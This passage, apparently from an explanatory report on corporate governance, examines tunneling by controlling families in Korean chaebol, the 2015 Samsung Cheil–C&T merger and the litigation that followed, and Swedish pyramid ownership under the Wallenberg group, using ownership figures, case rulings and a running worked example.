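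The third official figure is the number of companies covered by the rules against giving undue benefits to a controlling family. These rules apply to companies in which the family owns at least 20 percent, and to those companies' majority-owned subsidiaries. In 2026 they covered 431 of the first kind and 616 of the second, or 1,047 in all. 김 (2026), in *대기업집단 사익편취 규제대상 1047개…사상 첫 1000개 돌파*, reports that the total jumped from 265 to 835 in 2022, after a change in the law widened the definition. Being covered by the rules is not evidence that a company has done anything wrong.

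A family can also take a company off the list by selling shares. The Chungs cut their stake in the logistics company Hyundai Glovis to just under 30 percent in 2015, when that was the threshold for listed companies, and to just under 20 percent in 2022, after the threshold fell. The sales kept Glovis outside the rules, but they also reduced the family's share of any money that other affiliates moved there.

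### Sales between affiliates

If families tunnel through trade, their group companies should do a lot of business with the companies in which the families own the largest stakes. The Commission's November 2026 figures, reported in *대기업 매출 35%가 계열사 간 거래…규제대상 회사 92%가 수의계약* (서, 2026), cover 2,871 companies in 102 groups. Their sales to affiliates in 2025 were worth 841 trillion won (roughly $600 billion), or 35 percent of their total sales. Foreign affiliates accounted for 23.5 percent of total sales and domestic ones for 11.5 percent. Much of the foreign trade is probably routine, such as a carmaker exporting to its own sales company in the United States.

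Domestic sales fit the tunneling prediction better. Where the family owned at least 20 percent of a company, affiliates in Korea bought 9.6 percent of its output. That share rose to 17.8 percent where the family owned at least half of the company, and to 22.8 percent where it owned all of it. However, the 9.6 percent figure was slightly below the 10.9 percent average for all companies in family-headed groups.

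The figures also do not include prices. A company that sells to its affiliates at a fair price does not transfer value to the family, and the Commission acknowledges that such trade can save costs. The regulated companies made 92 percent of their domestic sales to affiliates without competitive bidding, up from 88.2 percent a year earlier. The lack of bidding does not show that the prices were unfair, but it leaves outside investors with no rival bids to compare them with.

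Fees for using the group's brand are particularly hard to judge, because nobody else buys the same licence. An inflated royalty would work like the rent on Hanna's pier. In family-headed groups, 82 percent of these royalties went to companies in which the family owned at least 20 percent (양, 2026, *대기업 국내 계열사 매출 35%가 내부거래…상표권 사용료도 5년째 증가*). But the brand often belongs to a holding company, in which the family usually has a large stake, so some of this concentration would exist even if every royalty were fair.

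### Two studies of deals

Share prices can show who gains from a particular deal. Suppose Hanna owns 20 percent of Northbank and 80 percent of a cannery worth $600,000, and Northbank buys the cannery for $1 million. She loses $80,000 as a Northbank shareholder and gains $320,000 as the cannery's main owner. If investors recognise that Northbank is overpaying, its shares should fall when it announces the purchase, even though Hanna becomes richer.

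Bae, Kang and Kim (2002), in *Tunneling or Value Added?*, looked for this pattern in about a hundred Korean mergers between 1981 and 1997. They measured the market-adjusted change in the buyer's share price when it announced the merger, and the change in value of the other companies in its group. Chaebol buyers' shares fell on average, so their outside investors lost. The controlling shareholders gained on average because the mergers raised the value of other companies in which they had stakes.

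The buyers' shares may also have fallen because many of these mergers rescued weak affiliates, and investors may learn from a rescue that the affiliate was in worse trouble than they had thought. Chaebol companies also commonly guaranteed each other's debts at the time, so letting the affiliate fail could have cost the buyer even more. The gains elsewhere in the group are still what one would expect if the buyer's shareholders were paying for the rescue.

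Baek, Kang and Lee (2006), in *Business Groups and Tunneling*, studied deals with more visible prices, namely private offerings between 1989 and 2000 in which a company sold new shares, or bonds convertible into shares, to selected buyers. An affiliate that pays more than the market price transfers value to the issuer, while one that pays less gains value from it. A family should therefore prefer a high price when it has a larger claim on the issuer, and a low price when it has a larger claim on the buyer.

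When chaebol companies sold securities to affiliates at a premium and the controlling shareholder stood to gain overall, the issuer's announcement return was 8.8 percentage points higher than that of other issuers, and the buyer's was 5.8 points lower than that of other buyers.

This is stronger evidence of tunneling than the disputed Indian profit figures, because researchers can see the price and identify both parties. Different energy bills or repair costs cannot explain why an affiliate paid too much for shares. However, the study covers only one kind of deal, so it does not show how much value families moved in total. Both samples also predate most of the current rules.

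### What the bans on cross-holdings left open

In 1986, Korea barred companies in the largest groups from direct cross-holdings, in which two companies own each other's shares. Three or more companies could still form a loop, with each owning shares in the next, until Korea banned new loops in 2014. Both bans now apply only to groups with assets above 0.5 percent of GDP. In 2024, 48 of the 88 groups on the Korea Fair Trade Commission's list were above this threshold, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's briefing *2024년 공시대상기업집단 지정 결과 발표 및 그 시사점* (2024). Smaller groups on the list, such as Sajo, only have to disclose their holdings.

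The 2014 ban left existing loops in place. A later reform removed the votes from shares that complete a loop, but only when a group first crosses the size threshold. Hyundai was already above the threshold, so it kept its votes. The law also restricts how insurers in large groups vote their shares in affiliates. An insurer may still vote on a listed affiliate's directors, the decision that matters most for control, as long as it and the other insiders together cast no more than 15 percent of the votes.

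Holding companies, which Korea prohibited until 1999, have been the main replacement for loops. By September 2025, 45 groups headed by an individual had converted to this structure, up from 8 in 2016, according to Asia Business Daily's *Controlling Shareholders of Large Conglomerates Still Maintain Control Over Affiliates Outside Holding* (2025). The families owned an average of 47.4 percent of their holding companies.

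Ownership in such a group runs in one direction, so investors can follow it more easily. But a holding company with several levels of subsidiaries is still a pyramid, and it can leave the family with as small a claim as a loop does. Under the current minimums, a new holding company must own at least 30 percent of a listed subsidiary, which must own at least 30 percent of a listed company below it. At those minimums, a family that owns 47.4 percent of the holding company would have an α of 14.2 percent in the first subsidiary and 4.3 percent in the second. The 4.3 percent is slightly less than the Chungs' share of Kia's cash flow.

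Families also keep companies outside the holding-company structure. The converted groups had 384 such companies, 26 of which owned shares in the holding company itself. In another 32 cases, a holding company avoided the limits on what it could own directly by investing in a Korean company through a foreign affiliate.

In July 2026, the Commission proposed closing some of these gaps. Its plan, described by 김 (2026) in *공정위, 대기업 규율 '고삐'…사익편취·중복상장 기준 손질*, would raise the minimum stake in newly listed subsidiaries to 50 percent, the level for unlisted ones. In the same two-level example, α at the bottom would rise from 4.3 to 11.9 percent. The plan would also exclude treasury shares when calculating a family's stake. If a family owned 18 of a company's 100 shares and another 15 were treasury shares, the family would count as owning 18 of the remaining 85, or 21.2 percent, and come under the rules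 on undue benefits.

### What the Commercial Act changed

Recent changes to the Commercial Act, Korea's main company law, are meant to give outside investors more power whatever structure a family uses. Since July 2025, directors have owed a duty of loyalty to shareholders as well as to the company (OECD, 2025). The old duty did not clearly cover deals that hurt shareholders without costing the company anything. If Northbank issued cheap shares to Hanna, it would gain cash, but its other shareholders' stakes would lose value. The controversy over Samsung's 2015 merger also concerned a transfer of value between shareholders. Courts still have to decide how far the new duty goes in such cases.

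In February 2026, Parliament passed a law that normally requires companies to cancel newly bought treasury shares within a year and older ones within 18 months. A split or merger can no longer turn treasury shares into voting shares in another company, as happened in the Northbank example. In March, 102 listed companies decided to cancel treasury shares worth 15.8 trillion won, according to Financial News' *16 Trillion Won in Share Cancellations in a Month* (2026).

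A company may keep treasury shares for staff pay or for business purposes named in its charter if its shareholders approve every year, and a family with enough votes can help win that approval. Directors of listed companies who break the rules can be fined up to 50 million won, less than $40,000, according to the Justice Ministry (법무부) summary, *자기주식 소각을 의무화하는 ｢상법｣ 개정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2026).

A rule in force since July 2026 also limits a listed company's largest shareholder and its related parties to voting a combined 3 percent of the shares when electing any member of the audit committee. Mobis and the family hold 30 percent of Hyundai Motor but could vote only 3 percent in these elections. Since September, large listed companies have also had to elect two audit committee members separately from the other directors, so that a controller cannot first fill the board and then choose the committee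 from it.

Listed companies with assets of at least 2 trillion won, of which there were 210 at the end of 2025, must now also allow cumulative voting. Each share carries as many votes as there are seats to fill, and a shareholder can give them all to one candidate. In an example from the Ministry of Justice (법무부), in *기업의 결정에 주주의 다양한 시각을 더합니다* (2026), a minority with 26 shares and a majority with 74 vote to fill three seats. Under ordinary voting, the majority wins every seat. Under cumulative voting, the minority can give one candidate 78 votes, which guarantees it a seat because the majority's 222 votes are too few to put three candidates above 78.

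A group of shareholders needs more than 1/(n + 1) of the votes cast to be certain of a seat when a company elects n directors. This threshold is 25 percent for three seats but a third for two, so a company can weaken the rule by electing fewer directors at a time. A single director also cannot outvote the others, but can ask questions and obtain information.

All these reforms rely on boards and regulators to restrain a family. Yet Asia Business Daily's *Heads Retreat, Boards Rendered Powerless... Responsible Management Still Distant for Major Conglomerates* (2025) describes group heads who stay off the board and outside directors who approve proposals unchanged. Lee (2026), in *FTC's costly crackdown on conglomerates generates little return*, reports that the Commission has returned nearly 290 billion won in fines since 2022 after judges overturned its sanctions, though it also imposed 1.82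 trillion won in new fines in the first nine months of 2026.

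## What did the Samsung succession show?

The Lee family spent two decades passing control of Samsung from its chairman, Lee Kun-hee, to his son Lee Jae-yong. One step in the handover, a 2015 merger, led to criminal trials, lawsuits and two international arbitrations. The records of these cases describe a deal between affiliates in far more detail than outside investors normally see.

### The Everland bonds

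In 1996 Everland, an unlisted Samsung company that ran an amusement park, issued bonds that holders could convert into shares at 7,700 won each. It first offered them to its shareholders, many of them other Samsung companies. Nearly all declined, and the board sold the bonds to Lee Kun-hee's four children. After converting them, the children owned nearly two-thirds of Everland. One of the four, Lee Jae-yong, had paid about 4.8 billion won for roughly 32 percent. Prosecutors later argued that each share had been worth at least 85,000 won.

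No assets left Everland, but its existing shareholders now owned a much smaller part of it. Korea's Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was not a crime, because those shareholders had been free to buy the bonds themselves and the low price therefore did not breach the managers' duty to Everland. A court in a civil case later ordered Lee Kun-hee to pay 13 billion won to one of the affiliates that had turned down the bonds.

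Everland acquired a large stake in Samsung Life in the late 1990s, which put the children's shares near the top of the group. Everland renamed itself Cheil Industries and went public in 2014.

### Why merge Cheil and C&T?

By early 2015 Cheil owned about 19 percent of Samsung Life, which owned 7.2 percent of Samsung Electronics, the group's most valuable company. Samsung C&T, a construction and trading company, owned another 4.06 percent of Samsung Electronics. These figures come from *Award* (Heiskanen, Garibaldi and Thomas, 2023), the arbitrators' decision in the first Elliott case. Lee Jae-yong owned about 23 percent of Cheil and no shares in C&T. The family as a whole owned about 42 percent of Cheil and 1.4 percent of C&T.

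Lee Kun-hee had a heart attack in May 2014, and his children faced an inheritance tax bill of several billion dollars. A year later, Cheil and C&T announced that they would merge. C&T's shareholders would get 0.35 of a Cheil share for each share they held, and the merged company would take the C&T name.

The merger put C&T's stake in Samsung Electronics into a company where Lee was the largest shareholder. Before the merger, he owned 23 percent of Cheil, which owned 19 percent of Samsung Life, which owned 7.2 percent of Samsung Electronics. This gave him a claim on about 0.3 percent of Samsung Electronics' profits through Cheil. Afterwards, he owned 16.5 percent of a company that held 4.06 percent of Samsung Electronics directly and more through Samsung Life, which raised his claim to about 0.9 percent without his having to buy any shares. His stake in Cheil's own businesses fell from 23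 to 16.5 percent, and it would have fallen further if C&T's shareholders had received more shares.

Samsung gave commercial reasons for the merger. Both companies had construction businesses, and the merged company was supposed to grow in fashion, food, leisure and biotechnology. At least 21 Korean securities analysts viewed the deal favourably.

### How the law set the ratio

Korean law bases the ratio in such a merger on the two companies' average share prices over a period of up to a month before the announcement. The averages were 55,767 won for C&T and 159,294 won for Cheil, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.35.

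The boards could adjust each company's formula price by no more than 10 percent, so they had little choice over the ratio, but they could choose the date. The Korean Corporate Governance Service, which advises institutional investors, told the pension fund that the timing was the worst possible for C&T's shareholders. C&T's share price was at its lowest in five years relative to the book value of its assets. The American hedge fund Elliott calculated in March 2015 that the shares were trading at about half the value of what C&T owned.

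One analyst thought fear of the merger was partly responsible for C&T's low share price. If so, the formula made the problem worse, because investors who expected a bad deal would pay less for the shares, and the lower price then gave them a worse ratio.

Samsung's defenders could reply that holding companies often trade at a discount and that market prices are harder to manipulate than a board's valuation. A Seoul court rejected Elliott's attempt to block the shareholders' meeting. It noted that C&T's shares had risen after the announcement and found no proof that the ratio was manifestly unfair.

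### How much did C&T's shareholders lose?

Cheil had 135 million shares and C&T had 156.2 million. C&T's shareholders received 0.35 new shares for each share they held, for a total of 54.7 million, or 28.8 percent of the merged company. The family ended up with 30.4 percent, according to DW's *Samsung maneuvering unfolds*.

Other valuations imply higher ratios. The National Pension Service, which runs Korea's public pension fund, owned shares in both companies. Its research team first put the fair ratio at 0.64, within a range of 0.40 to 0.89. Its later figure was 0.46, but by then the fund's managers were pressing for a result that favoured the merger.

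A court case produced another estimate. Shareholders who opposed the merger could require C&T to buy their shares, and C&T offered 57,234 won each. The Seoul High Court raised this to 66,602 won, based on market prices before Cheil's listing in December 2014, because it thought expectations of a merger had affected later prices. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2022. The courts did not set a new merger ratio, but at 66,602 won it would be about 0.42 if Cheil's price stayed the same.

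In the table, the merged company is worth 30.2 trillion won (roughly $27 billion), which is the combined value of the two companies at the prices used in the formula.

| Fair ratio, if the estimate is right | C&T shareholders' part of the merged company | Family's part | Value C&T shareholders lost by receiving 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (the actual ratio) | 28.8% | 30.4% | None |
| 0.42 (implied by the court's price) | 32.6% | 28.9% | 1.1 trillion won |
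| 0.46 (pension fund's later estimate) | 34.7% | 28.0% | 1.8 trillion won |
| 0.64 (pension fund's first estimate) | 42.5% | 24.8% | 4.1 trillion won |

For every 100 won that moved from C&T's shareholders to Cheil's, the family gained about 42 won on its Cheil shares and lost 1.4 won on its C&T shares. The family gained about 0.7 trillion won if the fair ratio was 0.46, and about 1.7 trillion won if it was 0.64.

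Elliott's expert put the total transfer much higher, at 8.6 to 9.6 trillion won. He added up the value of everything each company owned instead of using share prices, and he was working for a party seeking damages.

Both companies' shares rose by about 15 percent when they announced the merger, so share prices do not show a simple transfer of value between their shareholders. Experts for the Korean government took the rise as a sign that investors expected the merged company to be worth more than its parts. But the press had been predicting the merger for months, so the prices may already have reflected any transfer. When shareholders approved the deal, C&T's shares fell from 69,300 to 62,110 won, which suggests that investors would have welcomed a rejection. Cheil's shares also fell after the vote, though, so the drop in C&T's price was not just a transfer either.

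The court's price is the best independent evidence that the ratio undervalued C&T, but it does not show whether Cheil was overvalued. The case therefore gives good reason to think that value moved to the family, without establishing how much.

### The deciding vote

The merger needed two-thirds of the votes cast at C&T's meeting, and Samsung's insiders had far fewer. C&T sold its treasury shares to a friendly company, KCC, which could vote them. Elliott had built up a 7.12 percent stake and campaigned against the deal, calling it a textbook case of tunneling. It had also bet that Cheil's shares would fall.

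The pension fund was the largest single shareholder, with 11.21 percent. It owned less than 5 percent of Cheil, so it stood to lose about 6.4 won for every 100 won that moved to Cheil's shareholders. Its rules required it to oppose mergers likely to damage shareholder value and to send difficult decisions to a committee of outside experts. That committee had just opposed a similar merger in the SK group.

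According to the English judge Foxton (2026), in *Republic of Korea v Elliott Associates, LP*, President Park Geun-hye ordered her aides in late June 2015 to make sure that the merger went through. The health ministry, which supervises the fund, then told its managers to keep the decision away from the outside experts. An internal committee decided instead, and eight of its twelve members voted for the merger.

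The committee had seen an estimate that combining the businesses would add about 2 trillion won of value. The fund's own auditors later found that researchers had produced this figure in four hours and had kept raising their forecast of sales growth until the benefit covered the fund's loss from the ratio.

C&T's shareholders approved the merger with 69.5 percent of the votes cast, including the fund's 13.2 percent. Support would have been 56.3 percent if the fund had voted against the merger, and only 64.9 percent even if it had not voted.

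Other outside investors voted in favour alongside the pension fund, including state investment funds from Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi, and most of the small shareholders who took part. The government argued in its defence that the pension fund had voted as one shareholder among others and had not aimed its decision at Elliott, according to KED Global's *S.Korea files to revoke PCA ruling in favor of Elliott* (2023). President Park later said she had been worried about a foreign hedge fund attacking a leading Korean company.

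### Bribery and the criminal trials

In August 2017 a Seoul court convicted Lee Jae-yong of bribing President Park Geun-hye and her confidante, Choi Soon-sil, in return for help with the succession. The bribes included money for the riding career of Choi's daughter. After several appeals, Lee received a final sentence of two and a half years in January 2021. He was paroled that August, and President Yoon Suk-yeol pardoned him a year later. Park was sentenced to 20 years in 2020 for bribery and other offences, and pardoned in December 2021. The health minister and the pension fund's chief investment officer each received two and a half years for their part in the fund's decision.

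The courts found that Lee had sought help with the succession in general, so these convictions do not prove that he bought the fund's vote. In Park's case, the Seoul High Court did not accept that the bribes were payment for the merger, because shareholders had already approved it when she asked Lee for money on 25 July 2015.

Prosecutors brought a separate case about the merger itself in 2020. They accused Lee and other executives of manipulating share prices to obtain a favourable ratio, and of accounting fraud at Samsung Biologics, a drug manufacturer in which Cheil had a large stake. A court acquitted them all in February 2024. The Seoul High Court upheld the acquittals a year later, and the Supreme Court made them final on 17 July 2025. The High Court accepted that the succession was one purpose of the merger, but found that it had business purposes too. It also thought the executives'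 campaign to win the vote could well have been a normal, lawful response to Elliott.

### Two claims against Korea

Elliott sought $770 million from the Korean government under the Korea-US trade agreement. In 2023 the arbitrators awarded it $48.5 million. They agreed that the vote had locked in a transfer of value. But they refused to assume that C&T's shares would have risen to the full value of its assets if the merger had failed, because Elliott itself had bought at a discount and C&T would still have belonged to a chaebol. They therefore compared the share price on the day before the vote with what Elliott eventually received.

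Korea challenged the award in London, and Foxton partly set it aside in February 2026. Solicitors Journal's *Republic of Korea v Elliott Associates* describes the dispute as being about whether the pension fund's acts counted as Korea's. The case went back to the arbitrators, who had to decide whether the president's office and the ministry had caused Elliott's loss. On 30 September 2026 they ruled that the government's intervention had caused the loss and awarded the same damages. With interest and costs, the total was about $113 million, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea ordered to pay nearly $50 mil. to Elliott* (2026). The Korea Times' *Korea accepts int'l arbitration in favor of Elliott in Samsung merger case* (2026) reports that the government decided in October not to challenge the ruling again.

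Another American investor, Mason, won about $32 million in April 2024. The arbitrators held that the pension fund was not part of the state, but that the government's interference had still caused the loss. They concluded that without this interference, the outside experts would have decided the fund's vote and opposed the merger. A Singapore court rejected Korea's challenge in 2025, and Korea did not appeal. Korean taxpayers bear the cost of both awards, although any transfer of value went to Cheil's shareholders.

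### Claims by Korean shareholders

On 29 October 2026 a Seoul court dismissed a claim by 25 former C&T shareholders against Lee, the company and its directors. The shareholders had argued that the merger ratio was unfair and that the directors should not have approved it. According to *삼성물산 소액주주들, 사측·이재용 회장 상대 손배소 패소…6년 8개월만에 1심 결론* (안, 2026), the court said that strengthening Lee's control was not the merger's only purpose. It also said that the ratio followed the law and was not markedly unfair, and that it saw no sign of abnormal price manipulation.

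The pension fund's own suit against Lee, C&T and others is still at the first stage. The fund argues that the merger overvalued Cheil and undervalued C&T. 안 puts the claim at about 500 million won, less than 0.5% of what the fund would have lost if the fair ratio was 0.46.

The rulings conflict less than they first appear to, because each body answered a different question. The criminal courts required proof beyond reasonable doubt. The civil court asked whether the ratio was markedly unfair, a test that a ratio based on genuine market prices will usually pass. The arbitrators asked whether the government had mistreated a foreign investor, and measured its loss from the share price just before the vote. The judges who set the price for dissenting shareholders asked what a C&T share had been worth before the prospect of a merger affected it, and chose a figure 16 percent above the company's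 offer. A merger can therefore be lawful and still transfer value from outside investors to a controlling family.

### What the family holds now

Lee Kun-hee died in October 2020. *Samsung Family Completes Lee Kun-hee Share Inheritance*, by Woo and Jung, explains that his family divided most of his shares according to the legal inheritance ratios but gave Lee Jae-yong half of the Samsung Life stake. In December 2025 Lee Jae-yong's mother, Hong Ra-hee, gave him all her Samsung C&T shares, which took his stake in the company above 20 percent. His sisters own another 6.8 and 6.1 percent, according to Asia Economy's *Hong Rahee Donates Entire Samsung C&T Stake to Lee Jae-yong*.

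In October 2026 Hong agreed to give her son, Lee, Samsung Electronics shares worth 2.6 trillion won, with the transfer due on 12 November. Nam (2026), in *Samsung chairman to receive Samsung Electronics shares worth $1.94 bil. from mother*, reports that this would raise Lee's direct stake from 1.58 to 1.75 percent and leave Hong with 0.82 percent. The estimated gift tax is 1.56 trillion won, so passing on control by giving away shares is expensive.

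Lee also has indirect claims on Samsung Electronics through C&T, which owns about 5 percent of it, and Samsung Life, which owns 8.51 percent. Lee owns roughly 10 percent of Samsung Life and C&T owns 19 percent, so these indirect claims add about 2.2 percentage points to his direct stake in Samsung Electronics. He is therefore entitled to about 4 percent of the dividends on its ordinary shares, while the family, its affiliates and other insiders hold 19.7 percent of the votes. Because insurers hold some of those votes, the legal limit on insurers' voting can reduce the total to 15 percent in director elections. Lee still keeps control of Samsung Electronics only if other shareholders, including the pension fund, do not unite against him.

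## How have outside investors fared in Sweden?

Swedish families have controlled large companies with claims on profits as small as those of the chaebol families, yet researchers have found little sign that the families take money from outside investors. Even so, the companies' shares have often been cheap. Researchers can therefore use Sweden to study what a small α costs when tunneling is rare.

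### A shares and B shares

Swedish companies with two share classes usually call them A and B. Both receive the same dividend, but a B share typically has a tenth of an A share's vote. The law has capped the ratio at ten to one since the 1940s, though companies that already had a higher ratio could keep it. At the telecoms company Ericsson, the appliance maker Electrolux and the bearings maker SKF, a B share had a thousandth of a vote. Ericsson raised this to a tenth in August 2004.

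The change made control of Ericsson much more expensive. Ericsson's *Shareholders* lists about 262 million A shares and 3,110 million B shares at the end of 2025. To hold half the votes, a shareholder now needs at least 15.1 percent of the company, including every A share and some B shares. Under the old ratio, 3.9 percent would have been enough.

Many owners combine the two share classes with a pyramid. Adams and Ferreira report pyramids in 48 percent of the Swedish companies in the 2007 European survey. The middle level is often a closed-end investment company, a listed company that holds shares in other companies. Its investors cannot redeem their shares and can only sell them to someone else, so the shares may trade at a discount to the value of the portfolio.

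Holmén and Högfeldt (2009), in *Pyramidal Discounts*, calculated that in 2000 these investment companies controlled firms worth 57 percent of the Stockholm stock market, while the owners at the top had invested the equivalent of 2.6 percent. Two of the companies, Investor (part of the Wallenberg group) and Industrivärden (tied to the bank Handelsbanken), held most of this control.

### The Wallenberg holdings

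Bebchuk and colleagues report that in 1990 Investor held about 95 percent of the votes in Electrolux but less than 7 percent of the equity, and 40 percent of the votes in Ericsson but less than 4 percent of the equity. Family trusts owned only about 20 percent of Investor, so their claim on Electrolux's profits was below 1.4 percent. The exact figures are uncertain, because Holmén and Högfeldt report that Investor had only 46 percent of the votes in Electrolux and that the family's claim was 0.23 percent.

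The gap has since narrowed. The stakes in the table come from Investor AB's *Annual report 2025*. The last column is Investor's stake multiplied by 23 percent, the Wallenberg foundations' share of Investor's dividends.

| Company | Investor's share of the capital | Investor's share of the votes | Foundations' share of the cash flow (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saab | 30.2% | 39.7% | 6.9% |
| Electrolux | 17.9% | 30.4% | 4.1% |
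| Atlas Copco | 17.1% | 22.3% | 3.9% |
| Husqvarna | 16.8% | 33.8% | 3.9% |
| ABB | 14.4% | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| Ericsson | 9.9% | 24.8% | 2.3% |

The largest foundation alone holds 43 percent of Investor's votes with 20.1 percent of its capital. The gap between Investor's own shares of votes and capital in Electrolux has shrunk from about 88 percentage points to 12.5, but the foundations still have a very small claim on the cash flows of the companies at the bottom of the pyramid.

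Holmén and Högfeldt put the Wallenberg family's private holdings in Investor at less than 1 percent. The family's foundations spend their dividends mainly on scientific research, so most of the money moved up the pyramid would go there too, and family members would personally gain little. The family does get standing and influence from running some of Sweden's largest companies.

### Are the shares cheaper?

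In *Agency Costs of Controlling Minority Shareholders*, Cronqvist and Nilsson (2003) studied 309 listed Swedish companies using data from 1991 to 1997. Families used controlling-minority structures one and a half to two times as often as other owners, such as corporations and financial institutions. For the median company in each category, the estimated agency cost ranged from 6 to 25 percent of the company's value, measured by Tobin's q. This cost was largest where the controlling minority owner was a family.

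These companies chose their own structures, however, and a lower valuation does not show what the controller did with the missing value.

Voting premiums suggest that controlling shareholders in Sweden took little from outside investors. Nenova estimated the premium at only 1 percent in 1997. At the end of 2025, Investor's A shares cost 328.70 kronor, slightly less than its B shares at 330.40, even though they carry ten times the votes. Investors may prefer the B shares because they are easier to trade. About ten times as many B shares as A shares changed hands that year.

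But a contest for control of Investor is unlikely while the foundations hold nearly half the votes, so its low premium is weak evidence that private benefits are small. The premium also would not reflect money that a controller wastes without gaining much personally, because buyers pay extra for the chance to take private benefits, not to make poor investments.

### Theft and overinvestment

Suppose Hanna controls Northbank with 7 percent of its cash-flow rights, the average for the controlling owners of companies below Swedish investment companies in Holmén and Högfeldt's data. If she overcharges Northbank by $10,000 for the use of her pier, she gains a net $9,300, all of it at the outside investors' expense.

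Now suppose she spends $100,000 of Northbank's cash on a ferry worth $90,000. The outside investors again lose $9,300, but this time Hanna also loses $700. She will still buy the ferry if running a larger fleet is worth more than $700 to her. The share price should fall by the same amount in both cases, although only the ferry purchase wastes money.

Bebchuk and colleagues described this incentive to keep a company too large. With an α of 7 percent, a controller will sacrifice up to $13 of the company's value for each dollar of private benefit. Holmén and Högfeldt argue that this incentive explains the Swedish discounts better than tunneling does.

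They first applied the tests that Bertrand and colleagues had used in India and found no evidence of tunneling. That result is only moderately reassuring, because Siegel and Choudhury later showed how imprecise such tests can be, and an imprecise test can miss tunneling as easily as wrongly detect it. The tests also measure profits moving between companies, so they would not detect a sale of underpriced shares to the controller.

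Holmén and Högfeldt studied 13 investment companies between 1986 and 2000. The companies' shares sold at an average discount of about 26 percent, compared with 8 to 12 percent for British and American funds that held shares without seeking control. The discount averaged 30.9 percent in the half of the sample with the wider gaps between votes and cash-flow rights, and 20.4 percent in the other half. But the gap no longer had a clear effect in comparisons across companies once they accounted for how long the same owner had been in control. Thirteen companies are too few to separate the two influences well.

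Holmén and Högfeldt estimated the cost of active management by comparing each company's actual portfolio with the one it would have had if it had kept its January holdings all year. After administrative expenses, the median loss was 0.7 percent of the portfolio's value a year.

A small annual loss can produce a large discount. Suppose an investment company owns shares worth 100 million kronor. Every year it pays its shareholders 3 million in dividends and loses 1 million to expenses and poor investments. If this continues indefinitely, the shareholders will receive three-quarters of the money that leaves the company, so their shares are worth 75 million, a discount of 25 percent. With the actual figures, the same method gives a predicted discount of 25.3 percent, very close to the one Holmén and Högfeldt observed.

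The annual loss includes any private benefits as well as bad investments, so this match does not rule out theft. Evidence from companies lower down the pyramids points more directly to overinvestment. In a sample of 156 large non-financial companies between 1984 and 2000, about a third had an investment company as their controlling owner at some point. When these companies paid for new investment with retained profits, it added less than a krona of market value per krona spent. There was no such shortfall when they had to raise the money from lenders or new shareholders.

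The companies under investment-company control overinvested in the sense that they kept too much of their profit and earned too little on what they reinvested. They still invested less, relative to their assets, than the other companies. They were also older, larger and more profitable, and had more cash than they used.

The companies at the bottom of the pyramid sold for about 10 percent less than comparable companies, and the investment company's shares sold at a further discount. Together, the two discounts reduced the value of an outside investor's claim by more than 30 percent. As with Hanna's discount at Northbank, an investor who bought at the low price did not necessarily lose.

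### What happened to the discount?

Investor AB's shares traded at an average discount of 27 percent to its net assets between 1930 and 2002. At the end of 2025 the shares were worth 1,010 billion kronor and the net assets 1,087 billion, a discount of 7 percent. The asset figure includes Investor AB's own estimates for unlisted companies, which make up about a fifth of the portfolio. Using the lower book values for those companies, the shares traded at a premium of 6 percent.

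The formula above gives an implied annual loss of only 0.12 percent for a 7 percent discount and a dividend of about 1.6 percent of net assets. Investors apparently expect much less waste than they did in the 1990s. Since then, the wedge at companies such as Ericsson has narrowed, and shares in Investor have beaten the Swedish market for 15 years in a row. Anyone who bought at a 27 percent discount and sold at a 7 percent discount also benefited from a rise of about 27 percent in the share price relative to the value of the portfolio.

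These returns are evidence against any claim that a controlling minority must serve outside investors badly, but they do not show that overinvestment has ended in every company lower in the pyramid. In 2026 the struggling Electrolux raised 9.1 billion kronor by offering new shares to its existing shareholders. Investor contributed 1.7 billion, according to Investor AB's *Interim report January-June 2026* (2026), more than half the value of its Electrolux stake at the end of 2025. This may prove a good investment, or it may be an example of the habit Holmén and Högfeldt criticise, holding on to weak companies.

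### Why is there so little tunneling?

In the Electrolux share issue, Investor AB (2026) guaranteed that it would buy up to another 1.7 billion kronor of shares if other investors did not want them. This could have raised its stake enough to trigger the rule that a large owner must offer to buy everybody else's shares. The Swedish Securities Council, which rules on takeovers, granted an exemption but attached special voting requirements to the guarantee. Other investors took up their shares, so Electrolux Group (2026) did not need the guarantee.

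Swedish company law forbids decisions that give one shareholder an undue advantage at the expense of the company or other shareholders. Owners of a tenth of the shares also have several rights, such as asking for a special examiner to investigate the company or demanding a dividend of up to half the year's profit. These rights depend on the number of shares rather than votes, so a controlling shareholder can't use extra votes to block them. The dividend right should also limit overinvestment, but the law caps the payment at 5 percent of the company's equity.

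Good disclosure makes these rights easier to use. Sweden has strict accounting standards, effective tax enforcement and a free press, and investors can look up the main owners of every listed company. This makes it hard for a controller to hide an overpriced contract with their own private company. Investors can also easily see an unwise investment, such as a new factory, but it is hard to challenge because courts rarely second-guess honest business decisions.

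Holmén and Högfeldt put more weight on taxes. After a reform in 1990 and 1991, an investment company paid no tax on dividends it received and passed on to its shareholders, or on capital gains it reinvested. A controlling foundation was tax-exempt if it gave 90 percent of its dividends to scientific, social or humanitarian causes. Cash that reached the top of the pyramid therefore had to leave again, which encouraged the controller to keep profits in the companies below rather than move them up. Taxes can thus explain why there was little theft but also overinvestment.

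Nomination committees are another possible restraint. In most countries the board proposes its own new members, but in Sweden a committee made up mainly of the largest shareholders' representatives proposes them. Pension funds and other institutions can object to a candidate before the vote, although a controller can still win the vote. A governance code made these committees standard only in 2005, so they cannot explain the lack of tunneling in data that end in 2000.

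Reputation may matter more in a country with a small business elite. Jacob Wallenberg chairs Investor and is vice chair of Ericsson, while his cousin Marcus chairs Saab and the bank SEB. If one of these companies cheated its shareholders, the family would still have to deal with the same pension funds, lenders and ministers at the others. The family therefore has a strong reason to avoid theft, but less reason to avoid investments that look responsible and turn out badly.

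### Efficient owners or protected ones?

The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in *Controlling Shareholders and Corporate Governance* (2006) that researchers should distinguish efficient controlling shareholders from inefficient ones. A controller is efficient if outside investors gain more from its monitoring of managers than they lose to the private benefits it takes. Gilson saw Sweden as a country of mainly efficient controllers, because controlling owners are common there even though the law keeps private benefits low.

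Overinvestment complicates this conclusion. A controller who raises a company's value by 8 percent through monitoring and takes 1 percent in private benefits looks efficient. But if the same controller also loses 10 percent of the value through poor reinvestment, which measures of private benefits don't capture, outside investors would be better off without that controller.

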